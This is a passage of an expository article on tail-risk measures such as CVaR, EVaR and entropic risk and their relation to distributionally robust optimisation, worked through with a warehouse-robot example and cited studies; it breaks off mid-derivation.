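# Tail-risk measures and robustness to model error and distribution shift

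## Tail risk, model error and distribution shift

A tail-risk measure is a number that summarises the worst part of a range of possible losses. Banks use these measures to judge their exposure to rare disasters, engineers use them to design structures, and machine-learning researchers use them to train classifiers and plan robots' movements. A standard example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. Computing it requires a probability for every case, and those probabilities come from a model. The model can be wrong, and the world can change after the model is fitted. Many authors hold that minimising tail risk protects against both problems, but others doubt it.

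A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse might use a planner to compute its route from a map. The map shows the aisles and obstacles and gives the chance that the wheels slip on each stretch of floor. The planner can pick the route with the lowest average loss according to the map, or it can accept a longer route to avoid a small modelled chance of a crash. But the map is imperfect. An aisle mapped as dry may be wet half the time, and a shelf may stand where the map shows open floor. These errors make it unclear how much the cautious route is worth. A hospital faces the same problem when it trains a diagnostic classifier on patients in one city and uses it in another. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution on which someone optimised a system and the one the system meets in use.

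The nominal model is the probability distribution under which the planner or the hospital optimises. It is usually an estimate, often a rough one. In *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025) describe an engineer who does not know the true distribution of the loads on a structure and has only a few observed samples. The nominal model then puts equal weight on each sample. Small errors can matter a great deal in such problems. The paper cites an elastic microstructure that is optimal for one load but becomes the worst possible design after an infinitesimal change in that load.

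### Measuring the tail

Suppose, in an invented example, that the map implies four possible losses for a single delivery.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Delay | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Damaged parcel | 50 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Crash | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |

The mean loss is the sum of the last column, 10. It is the right number for someone who runs thousands of deliveries and cares only about the total, but it gives little information about the size of the loss on a bad day.

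Value-at-risk (VaR) is the level that the loss exceeds with probability α under the nominal model, where α is the share of worst outcomes being examined. (Many finance papers use 1 − α instead, so their "95% VaR" is VaR at α = 0.05.) The robot's loss exceeds 10 with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, so VaR at α = 0.10 is 10. If the loss can take only a few values, there may be no level that it exceeds with probability exactly α. VaR is then the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α.

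VaR marks where the tail begins but, as Dapogny and colleagues point out, gives no information about the outcomes beyond that point. If a crash cost 2,000 instead of 200, VaR at α = 0.10 would still be 10.

CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes under the nominal model. For α = 0.10 the worst tenth consists of the damaged parcels and the crashes, and the average is

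(0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 200) / 0.10 = 8 / 0.10 = 80.

For other values of α, the tail boundary can fall within an outcome's probability. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) explains how to split that outcome and count only the probability needed to fill the tail. At α = 0.05, crashes fill 0.02 of the tail and damaged parcels fill the remaining 0.03, so CVaR is (0.02 × 200 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 110.

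There is another way to compute the same number, and most of the practical appeal of CVaR comes from it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that for a random loss Z

CVaR = min over w of { w + E[(Z − w)⁺] / α },

where (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold w, and zero if it does not. To see why this works, raise w by one unit. The first term grows by 1, while the second shrinks by the probability of exceeding w, divided by α. The two effects cancel when that probability equals α, which happens at VaR. There the formula adds the average excess in the tail to VaR itself, and the result is the tail average.

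In the robot's case, w = 0 gives 0 + 10/0.10 = 100. At w = 10 the expected excess is 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 190 = 7, and the formula gives 10 + 70 = 80. At w = 50 the expected excess is 0.02 × 150 = 3, and the formula gives 50 + 30 = 80. Every threshold between 10 and 50 gives the same minimum, because exactly a tenth of the probability lies above each of them. VaR is the smallest of these thresholds, 10. The 1999 proof assumed a loss distribution without jumps. The sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete losses like these.

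The formula lets a computer search over the threshold and the decision together, without first finding VaR. If the losses are linear in the decision and the model has finitely many scenarios, the search can reduce to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large problems.

A smaller α is more cautious, because CVaR moves from the mean towards the largest modelled loss as α goes from 1 to 0. At α = 1, the "worst share" is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean, 10. At α = 0.50, CVaR is 20, because the same total of 10 is spread over half the probability. At α = 0.02, the tail consists entirely of crashes and CVaR is 200. Reducing α further doesn't change CVaR, because the nominal model contains no loss greater than 200.

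CVaR also belongs to the class of coherent risk measures, which the finance theorist Philippe Artzner and his colleagues introduced in the late 1990s. A coherent risk measure satisfies four conditions:

- It is monotone: if one decision never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- It shifts with constants, so that adding 5 to every loss adds 5 to the risk.
- It scales with size, so that doubling every loss doubles the risk.
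- It never penalises diversification: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Two popular measures fail these conditions, mild as they seem. The mean plus one standard deviation is not monotone. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.10 has a mean loss of −10 and a standard deviation of 30, so this measure assigns it a risk of 20, against 0 for holding no ticket. VaR fails on diversification. If two independent robots each lose 100 with probability 0.08 and nothing otherwise, VaR at α = 0.10 is 0 for each robot alone but 100 for the pair, because the chance that at least one has a loss is about 0.15. CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 106 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160.

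### What the nominal model can get wrong

All of these calculations assumed that the table was correct. Even if it is, the robot will sometimes crash, because knowing the odds doesn't reveal how the next delivery will turn out. This kind of uncertainty is chance. A cautious planner may accept a higher average loss to reduce the spread of losses, even when it treats every number on the map as correct.

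Error in the probabilities is a separate problem. Economists have distinguished known from unknown odds since John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight wrote about them in 1921. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg used to make the distinction famous in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. They dislike not knowing the probabilities, in addition to any dislike of chance itself.

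Suppose the warehouse floor is more slippery than the map implies, so that crashes have probability 0.06 instead of 0.02 and on-time deliveries 0.66 instead of 0.70. The mean loss is then 2 + 4 + 12 = 18. An outcome's likelihood ratio is its probability under the altered distribution divided by its probability under the nominal model. Here it is 3 for a crash, about 0.94 for an on-time delivery and 1 for the other outcomes. Multiplying each loss by its likelihood ratio and averaging under the nominal model gives the mean under the altered distribution, so Rockafellar can describe a collection of alternative models as a set of weights on the outcomes of a single model.

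The map may also omit an outcome. Suppose the robot can roll off a loading dock that the map does not show, with a loss of 1,000 and a true probability of 0.01, and the probability of an on-time delivery is lower by the same amount. The true mean loss is then 20, and half of it comes from an event to which the nominal model gives probability zero. The event is outside the model's support, the set of outcomes to which the model gives positive probability, so no finite likelihood ratio can turn zero into 0.01. Greater caution about the tail does not help to detect the problem either, because CVaR computed from the map cannot exceed 200 at any α.

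### Optimising with a model, and against it

Most machine learning starts from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. The nominal model is then the data set itself, so with 1,000 patients, each has probability 1/1,000. Training on CVaR at α = 0.10 instead minimises the average loss over the 100 patients with the highest loss, and this group changes as the parameters change.

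A Markov decision process (MDP) models a robot or other system that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which incurs a loss and leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find one with the lowest expected total loss, often with later losses discounted. For the warehouse robot, the states could be squares on a grid and the actions could be moves between them, and the map would supply the transition probabilities.

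Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) test their methods on path planning of this sort in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They note that the usual aim, minimising the expected total loss, ignores both how much the loss varies and how sensitive it is to errors in the model. Researchers had treated these two problems separately. Risk-sensitive MDPs replace the expected total loss with a risk measure such as CVaR, and robust MDPs minimise the loss under the worst of a set of plausible transition probabilities.

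The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) treats classifiers and MDPs as instances of one general problem, that of choosing a decision under a probability distribution. In all such problems, an optimiser tends to exploit the errors of its model. If a planner compares thousands of routes, it will probably choose one whose dangers the map understates. Kuhn and colleagues list the names that different fields have given to this effect, including the optimiser's curse and overfitting.

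Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a direct response. Instead of trusting one distribution, the designer states an uncertainty set, the set of alternative distributions against which a guarantee is to hold, and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. In symbols, with decision x, loss ℓ and uncertainty set 𝒫, the problem is

min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

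Suppose the robot also has a longer route with a certain loss of 15. The original route is better under the nominal model, with a mean loss of 10. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every distribution in which the crash probability is between 0.02 and 0.06 and the probability of an on-time delivery changes to compensate. The original route then has a worst-case mean loss of 18, so DRO selects the longer one. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.10 also selects the longer route, whose CVaR is 15 compared with 80 for the original, even though that calculation doesn't account for uncertainty about the crash probability.

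The solution to a DRO problem depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set. Herbert Scarf, who is usually considered the method's pioneer according to Kuhn and colleagues, studied in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, sets defined this way include some implausible ones. Later work often uses all distributions within some distance of the nominal model. The designer can shrink this set as data accumulate, and in the limit DRO coincides with ordinary optimisation.

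### Two meanings of "robust"

A decision is distributionally robust if a bound on its expected loss holds for every distribution in a stated uncertainty set. The original route is distributionally robust with a bound of 18 for the set just described. An estimate or decision is statistically robust if small errors or contamination in the data change it only a little. The terms are easy to confuse because the statistician Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, which is closer to the statistical sense. In Huber's contamination model, the data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one that the analyst wants to disregard.

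Suppose the probabilities in the robot's table come from a log of 100 deliveries, two of which record a loss of 200. The designer should give those two records extra weight if they were real crashes and the next warehouse may have more of them, but less weight or none if a faulty sensor produced them. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar opposition in the mathematics, where replacing the worst distribution in a DRO problem with the best one recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics. CVaR puts all its weight on the largest losses, which seems prudent as protection against a worse distribution but makes it less robust to bad data, since a few false records can move the estimate a long way.

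There are three views of tail-risk minimisation. The first is that it is already a form of robustness, because CVaR equals, by convex duality, the expected loss under the worst of a certain set of altered models. The second is that robustness needs its own set of shifts, which the designer must choose from knowledge of what may change rather than accept the set implied by the choice of α. The third is that tail-risk measures are themselves fragile, because they depend on the rare outcomes for which data are poorest.

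## The view that minimising tail risk is a form of robustness

The argument for this view is that CVaR equals the largest expected loss over a certain uncertainty set. A planner that minimises CVaR under its map therefore also minimises the worst-case expected loss over many other maps, and its designer doesn't have to guess which of them is right. The protection this gives depends on which maps are in the set.

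### The dual theorem

For a random loss Z and a nominal model P, the theorem is

CVaR at level α = max of E_Q[Z] over all distributions Q whose likelihood ratio to P is at most 1/α.

Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives the version for finitely many outcomes. If outcome i has loss zᵢ and nominal probability pᵢ, then

CVaR = max { Σ qᵢzᵢ : Σ qᵢ = 1, 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α }.

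At α = 0.10, an altered model can give any outcome up to ten times the probability that the map gives it, and can also lower that probability, even to zero. The worst such model for the delivery robot raises the probability of the largest loss to this cap, then does the same for the next largest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

| Outcome | Loss | Nominal probability | Ten times nominal | Worst altered model |
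|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Delay | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Damaged parcel | 50 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Crash | 200 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The expected loss under the last column is 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 200 = 80, which is also the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes.

To prove the theorem for finitely many outcomes, first check that no allowed model can produce an expected loss above CVaR. Take any allowed probabilities qᵢ and any threshold w. Because the qᵢ add up to 1,

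Σ qᵢzᵢ = w + Σ qᵢ(zᵢ − w) ≤ w + Σ qᵢ(zᵢ − w)⁺ ≤ w + (1/α) Σ pᵢ(zᵢ − w)⁺.

The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second replaces each qᵢ with its cap. Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise the last expression over w to obtain CVaR. Since the inequality holds for every w, it holds at the minimum too.

The last step is to show that an allowed model reaches CVaR. One such model assigns each outcome with a loss above VaR its full cap pᵢ/α, assigns the remaining probability to outcomes with a loss equal to VaR, and assigns zero to outcomes with a loss below VaR. The nominal probability of a loss above VaR is at most α, so the caps for those outcomes add up to at most 1. The nominal probability of a loss at or above VaR is at least α, so the remaining probability fits under the caps for outcomes with a loss equal to VaR. The model's mean loss is the average over the worst share α, which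 is CVaR.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a "perturbation budget". At α = 1 the budget is 1, so no outcome can become more probable. No outcome can become less probable either, because the probabilities must still sum to 1, and the set of allowed models therefore contains only the nominal model. The set grows as α falls.

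The equality holds for every decision, so minimising CVaR is the same problem as DRO with this uncertainty set. It is also an easy form of DRO. The formula with the threshold w turns a search over decisions and altered models into a single minimisation, which is convex if the loss is convex in the decision. (An outcome here is a complete delivery; applying the theorem step by step in an MDP raises further difficulties.)

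### A bound for every large enough group

The same set has a second description, which involves no altered models at all. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the nominal population. In symbols, Q is in the set if

P = βQ + (1 − β)R

for some β ≥ α and some other distribution R, which describes everyone outside the group.

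The two descriptions agree because a group can't contain more of anything than the whole population does. If Q describes a group that makes up a share β ≥ α of the population, then βQ is at most P at every outcome, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/β ≤ 1/α. Conversely, if the ratio is at most 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives the distribution R of the remaining population.

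Suppose a hospital trains its classifier on 1,000 patients, and the 100 patients with the highest losses have an average loss of 0.6. Then no group of 100 or more of these patients has an average loss above 0.6, whether the group is patients over 80, patients from one clinic or a combination nobody has thought to examine. If the hospital later serves a population that resembles one of these groups, the bound also applies to that population.

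This matters most where the groups are unknown or unrecorded. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that lenders in the United States generally cannot ask applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. A lender therefore can't train directly on the loss of the worst-off racial group, but it can still minimise CVaR, which bounds the loss of every group larger than the chosen size.

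However, the bound can be very loose. If a test misdiagnoses one patient in ten purely at random, and each misdiagnosis has a loss of 1, then CVaR at α = 0.10 is 1, because the misdiagnosed patients make up a tenth of the population. But no group defined by age, clinic or any other recorded feature has an average loss above 0.10.

Duchi and colleagues deal with this case by assuming that the mix of features changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. The right quantity is then the CVaR of the expected loss given the features, which is 0.10 in the example. CVaR of the raw loss is still a valid upper bound, but it is looser than this one unless the features determine the outcome. The tighter bound is harder to compute because each patient is usually the only one with exactly those features, so the data contain no direct estimate of the expected loss given the features.

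### How far the bound reaches

Suppose the robot moves to a warehouse where crashes have probability 0.10 instead of 0.02, while the other outcomes keep their relative frequencies. Under the nominal model, the other outcomes have a total probability of 0.98 and contribute 6 to the mean. They now contribute 6 × 0.90/0.98, or about 5.5, and crashes contribute 20, so the expected loss is about 25.5. The likelihood ratio for a crash is 5, so the theorem covers this shift. The expected loss is well below the bound of 80.

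If the probability of a crash rises to 0.50, crashes contribute 100 to the expected loss and the other outcomes about 3, for a total of about 103. The bound of 80 fails because crashes have become 25 times as probable, and the cap on that increase was 10. Only 2% of nominal deliveries are crashes, so a group in which half the deliveries are crashes can make up at most 4% of the total. To cover this shift, a planner needs α = 0.04, where CVaR is 125.

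The theorem stops covering this kind of shift when the crash probability passes 0.20, but the expected loss doesn't reach 80 until the probability is about 0.38. The gap exists because the worst altered model also removes every on-time delivery and every delay, which a slippery floor doesn't do. The theorem guarantees the bound for every distribution in the set, but a distribution outside the set may also satisfy it.

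Minimising CVaR gives the smallest available bound that holds over the whole set, but this does not guarantee a lower loss under the shift that actually occurs. If the map is right, the longer route that CVaR selects costs 5 more per delivery than the original route. The original route remains better on average until the crash probability passes about 4.6%, more than double the mapped figure. Duchi and Namkoong make the same point about training, where the worst-case method is not guaranteed to beat ERM under shifts that are not the worst case.

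### The sets behind other risk measures

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) showed that every risk measure satisfying the four conditions for coherence, including CVaR, can be written as the largest expected loss over a set of scenarios. Each scenario is a probability distribution over the outcomes.

Taking the largest expected loss over such a list of scenarios always gives a coherent measure. Expected loss is monotone, shifts with constants and scales with the size of the position, and taking the maximum preserves these properties. The risk of two positions together also cannot exceed the sum of their separate risks, because the combined risk comes from a single scenario applied to both, while each separate risk comes from the scenario that is worst for that position.

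The converse needs some convex analysis. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and a measure satisfies the four conditions. The conditions on scaling and diversification make the measure a convex function of the losses that scales with them, and any such function is the maximum of a family of weighted sums of the losses. Monotonicity rules out negative weights. The condition on constants forces the weights to add to 1, because adding 5 to every loss must add 5 to the risk. Each set of weights is therefore a probability distribution, and the family is an uncertainty set.

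VaR can't be written as the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set. If it could, the VaR of a pair of robots would be at most the sum of their separate VaRs, but VaR was 0 for each of the two independent robots and 100 for the pair. Minimising VaR therefore doesn't come with this kind of guarantee.

Replacing the cap on each likelihood ratio with a limit on an average gives a different coherent measure. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the largest expected loss over all distributions with KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log α, a set usually called a Kullback-Leibler ball. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give this form for rewards.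 For losses it becomes

EVaR = min over β > 0 of (1/β) log( E_P[exp(βZ)] / α ) = max { E_Q[Z] : KL(Q‖P) ≤ −log α }.

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) derives EVaR from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities. Under the inequality, the probability that the loss Z is at least t is at most exp(−βt) E_P[exp(βZ)], for any β > 0. Setting this expression equal to α and solving for t gives an upper bound on VaR. EVaR is the lowest such bound over all β > 0.

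EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same α, because the Kullback-Leibler ball contains CVaR's entire set. If every likelihood ratio is at most 1/α, the average of their logarithms is at most log(1/α), which is the ball's radius. For the robot at α = 0.10, the radius is log 10 ≈ 2.30 and EVaR is about 149.5. The worst distribution in the ball has a crash probability of about 0.73, roughly 36 times the nominal figure. The ball can include such a large ratio on a rare outcome if the ratios on other outcomes keep the average low enough. The shift to 50% crashes has a divergence of about 1.27, so EVaR covers it, although CVaR at the same α does not.

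The exponential or entropic risk measure replaces the limit with a penalty. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, treat CVaR and entropic risk as two versions of one formula, in which altered models compete to produce the largest expected loss minus a charge for their distance from the nominal model. In CVaR the charge is zero up to the cap on the likelihood ratio and infinite above it. In entropic risk it is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

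(1/γ) log E_P[exp(γZ)] = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − KL(Q‖P)/γ }.

Here γ > 0 controls the degree of caution. The equation implies that the expected loss under any Q with finite divergence is at most the entropic risk plus KL(Q‖P)/γ. At γ = 0.02, the robot's entropic risk is about 40.6. If the crash rate shifts to 10%, the bound is about 45 and the actual expected loss is 25.5. If it shifts to 50%, the bound is about 104 and the actual expected loss is 103. The guarantee holds for a shift of any size, provided the divergence is finite, but the bound rises as the shift grows. Entropic risk is not coherent, because it doesn't scale in proportion to the losses. Doubling every loss raises the robot's entropic risk from about 41 to about 206.

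Duchi and Namkoong use a broader family of sets based on f-divergences, which average some convex function of the likelihood ratio under the nominal model. Examples include the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. Duchi and Namkoong explain that the worst-case expected loss over any of these sets equals a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of α, so protecting against any of them amounts to controlling the tail.

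### Learning for groups without knowing them

Duchi and Namkoong give a theoretical example in which minimising CVaR recovers, without group labels, an answer that would normally require them. The population contains several groups, each scattered with the same normal noise around its own centre, and the task is to choose a point with a small squared distance to the data. At α = 1, the best point is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α falls to 0, the best point moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group centres, which minimises the worst group's expected loss. For example, if 90% of people are in a group centred at 0 and 10% are in a group centred at 10, the best point moves from 1 towards 5.

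The paper's main image experiment tests a similar idea with handwritten and typewritten digits. Duchi and Namkoong started with 60,000 handwritten training images and replaced between 0 and 10% of them with typewritten ones. The classifier had to recognise the digit without information about which kind of image it was. They trained the final stage of the classifier in two ways, by ERM and by a robust method, and measured its errors on separate test sets of each kind.

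The robust method used a chi-square ball instead of CVaR's uncertainty set. Its dual form penalises the squared excess of the loss over a threshold, whereas CVaR penalises the excess itself. The results below are for a ball of radius 50, the setting the paper reports in detail.

| Typewritten share of training images | ERM error on typewritten digits | Robust error on typewritten digits |
|---|---|---|
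| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

Error on handwritten digits, the majority, stayed below 1%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The improvement on typewritten digits was often larger for the hard ones. For instance, when 0.17% of digits were typewritten, error on typewritten nines fell from 19.0% to 10.8%.

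The theory covers only some of these results. A radius of 50 allows an average squared likelihood ratio of up to 101. A group with share s has a likelihood ratio of 1/s on its own members and zero on everyone else, so its average squared ratio is 1/s. The ball therefore contains every group with a share of at least 1/101, or just under 1%. Typewritten digits are inside it in the last two rows and outside it in the first two. The large gain at 10% fits the theory well. The method also helped at 0.1%, beyond its guarantee, but the results there were less consistent, and the robust method did slightly worse on typewritten threes. With no typewritten training images, its use raised the error on sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%.

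Duchi and Namkoong describe the effects as "not always strong" and suspect that this is because typewritten digits are not the worst case the method prepares for. A second test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. Accuracy on the hardest breed, counting a prediction as correct if the breed was among the top five guesses, rose from 3% to 17%. But overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which would not happen if the method simply traded average performance for tail performance. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that the robust objective was also acting as a regulariser, which limits overfitting.

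Other researchers have since applied tail-risk measures to whole environments, such as hospitals or days, instead of single data points. Londschien starts from anchor regression, which fits a linear model and penalises its average squared bias across environments. In one of his examples, 90% of the data come from environments with small shifts and 10% from environments with shifts three times as large in another direction. The ordinary penalty protects against the rare shifts only if it is at least ten times its base strength, but it then also guards against large shifts in every other direction, which makes the model less accurate on the common environments. If CVaR at α = 0.10 replaces the average, the base strength is enough. He applies CVaR only to the bias because applying it to the total error would also give extra weight to environments that are merely noisy.

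### The conditions for the guarantee

CVaR is provably equal to a worst-case expected loss, but whether minimising it protects a particular system depends on four conditions.

The new distribution may drop outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, but it may not add any. Godbout and Durand note that the perturbations behind CVaR are multiplicative and so affect only events with nonzero probability. This excludes events to which the nominal model assigns zero probability, such as the unmapped loading dock.

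The likelihood ratio must be at most 1/α at every outcome, which is a strict condition when losses have no upper limit. Jin and colleagues point out that CVaR's set contains no distribution with a heavier tail than the nominal one, because the likelihood ratio of such a distribution grows without limit as the loss increases. Suppose the nominal losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the true mean is 1.11. The ratio passes 10 at a loss of about 24 and continues to rise, so no positive α brings the true distribution into the set. The true expected loss in this example is still far below CVaR under the nominal model. But a 1% chance of drawing a loss from a distribution with infinite mean would make the true expected loss infinite, while CVaR under the nominal model would stay finite.

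The theorem covers changes in the probabilities of outcomes, but the loss attached to each outcome must stay the same. If the robot starts to carry medical equipment and the loss from a crash rises from 200 to 5,000, its expected loss rises to 2 + 4 + 100 = 106. This exceeds the bound of 80, even though every probability on the map is still correct.

Finally, the planner must know the tail of the nominal model. The bound of 80 depends on the map's figures for damaged parcels and crashes, the outcomes with the fewest observations. Duchi and Namkoong prove that protection against larger sets of shifts can require more data for this reason. For their chi-square ball, the error in the worst-case loss shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, but for some larger balls it shrinks only with the cube root. Their proof uses a loss that is usually zero and occasionally large, so the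 estimate depends on whether the rare event appears in the sample.

The robot's log of 100 deliveries has the same weakness. If the true crash probability is 0.02, about 13% of such logs contain no crash. A crash-free log with 72 on-time deliveries, 20 delays and 8 damaged parcels gives a CVaR of 42 at α = 0.10. The planner would report this as its worst-case bound, although the correct figure is 80.

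## The view that robustness needs its own set of shifts

People who hold this view accept that CVaR equals a worst-case expected loss, but they object to its uncertainty set. The set contains only models that reweight outcomes the original model already includes. Many model errors take other forms, such as a shelf that stands slightly to one side of its position on the map, or an event that nobody listed. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, argue that the designer should choose the set to suit the application, and that several popular choices are poor fits for many applications.

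### Losses outside the model

Suppose that in the new warehouse 10% of deliveries end with the robot rolling off the unmapped loading dock, at a loss of 1,000. The four mapped outcomes keep their relative frequencies in the other 90%. The expected loss is then 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 109, which exceeds the bound of 80 given by CVaR at α = 0.10. CVaR at α = 0.05 is 110, which happens to exceed 109, but the theorem doesn't cover this shift at any α. If 25% of deliveries end at the dock, the expected loss is 257.5. No α gives a bound that high, since the robot's CVaR never exceeds 200.

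In *Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, Anderson, Xu and Zhang prove the general result that CVaR tends to the largest loss on the nominal model's support as α goes to 0. CVaR always lies between VaR and that largest loss, and VaR tends to the largest loss, so CVaR must too. Their proof assumes a continuous distribution without isolated points. The robot's losses are isolated, but each has positive probability, so its CVaR still reaches the limit. At that limit, the planner minimises the worst loss on the map and ignores the probabilities.

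The size of the omitted loss matters as much as its probability. If that loss is 1,000, the dock has to account for about 19% of deliveries before the expected loss passes 200, but if it is 20,000, 1% of deliveries is enough.

EVaR has the same limitation, as does any measure whose set requires finite likelihood ratios. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) raises the problem for rare discrete events missing from the data. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) consider a nominal model that puts equal weight on each recorded value. A continuous true distribution gives those values a combined probability of zero, so no Kullback-Leibler ball around the nominal model contains it.

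A bound on expected loss can hold even if the set of shifts excludes the true distribution. If the recorded values lie close to the ones that will occur, the expected losses may be close too. But this defence depends on how close the values are, which likelihood ratios don't measure.

Some divergences do admit new outcomes, such as Gao and Kleywegt's example of Burg entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two distributions swapped. The probability that can move to new outcomes depends only on the radius of the set. At a radius of 0.1, up to about 9.5% can move, whether the new outcome is a scratched parcel or a destroyed building, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite if losses have no upper limit.

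### Actions with the same distribution of losses

CVaR depends only on how probable each loss is under the nominal model. If two actions have the same distribution of losses under that model, they have the same CVaR at every α, even if a small change in the input would lead to large losses for only one of them.

Suppose two routes both have the four-outcome distribution in the robot's table, but one passes 1 cm from a shelf and the other passes a metre from it. The map gives the shelf a fixed position, so the clearance doesn't affect the modelled losses. CVaR at α = 0.10 is 80 for both routes. If the real shelf is 2 cm closer to the aisle, the robot crashes on every delivery along the near route and the expected loss there is 200, while the expected loss on the far route is still 10.

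Other sets based on divergences don't separate the routes either. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite a proof that the worst-case expected loss over a Kullback-Leibler ball, or another divergence-based set, depends only on the nominal distribution of the loss. If an altered model gives different likelihood ratios to two outcomes with the same loss, both ratios can be replaced with their average, weighted by nominal probability. This leaves the expected loss unchanged and can't increase the divergence, because the divergence is a convex function of the ratios. The worst altered model can therefore give the same ratio to all outcomes with equal losses, so the cause of each loss doesn't affect the result.

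The elastic microstructure that Dapogny and colleagues mention has the same weakness as the near route, since a tiny change in load ruins it. An optimiser may be drawn to such designs, since passing close to a shelf usually saves time and the objective puts no price on it. (An attacker who looks for the most harmful small change poses a harder version of the problem.)

### Distance between outcomes

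Likelihood ratios also ignore how far apart two outcomes are. Moving the shelf by 2 cm and moving it by 20 metres both give probability to a position that had none, so both lie outside CVaR's set.

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with photographs. A camera that loses contrast records black pixels as somewhat lighter than they should be and white pixels as somewhat darker. The nominal model is the recorded image's histogram, which gives the share of pixels at each of 256 levels of grey. They compare it with the histograms of the true image and of a third image that is too dark to show much detail.

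| Distance from the recorded histogram | True image | Overly dark image |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Wasserstein distance | 30.7 | 84.0 |

A Kullback-Leibler ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one, so any decision has to guard against an irrelevant case. At a radius between 2.33 and 5.05, the ball includes the dark image but not the true one. The Wasserstein distance sensibly ranks the true image as closer than the dark one. Gao and Kleywegt chose the example to make this point, and it helps that grey levels have an obvious scale, whereas it is much less obvious how far a delay is from a crash.

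The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan states how much probability moves from each outcome to each other outcome, and its cost is the average distance moved. In the notation of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, slightly adapted,

W(P, Q) = min over Π of E_Π[‖ξ − ξ′‖],

where ξ has distribution P, ξ′ has distribution Q, and the plan Π is a joint distribution of the two. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the nominal model. Moving the shelf by 2 cm on every delivery costs 2, and so does moving it by 20 cm on a tenth of deliveries. A ball of radius 2 contains both.

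A guarantee over such a ball depends on how steeply the loss changes with the input. A loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant L if |ℓ(ξ) − ℓ(ξ′)| ≤ L‖ξ − ξ′‖ for every pair of inputs, so that moving the input by one unit changes the loss by at most L. Take any Q in the ball and the cheapest plan Π from P to Q. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E_Π[ℓ(ξ′) − ℓ(ξ)] ≤ L · E_Π[‖ξ′ − ξ‖] ≤ Lε.

The mean therefore rises by at most Lε. For CVaR, start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the threshold w. The excess (ℓ − w)⁺ is no steeper than ℓ, so its mean also rises by at most Lε, and the formula divides that mean by α. Let w be the best threshold under P. Then

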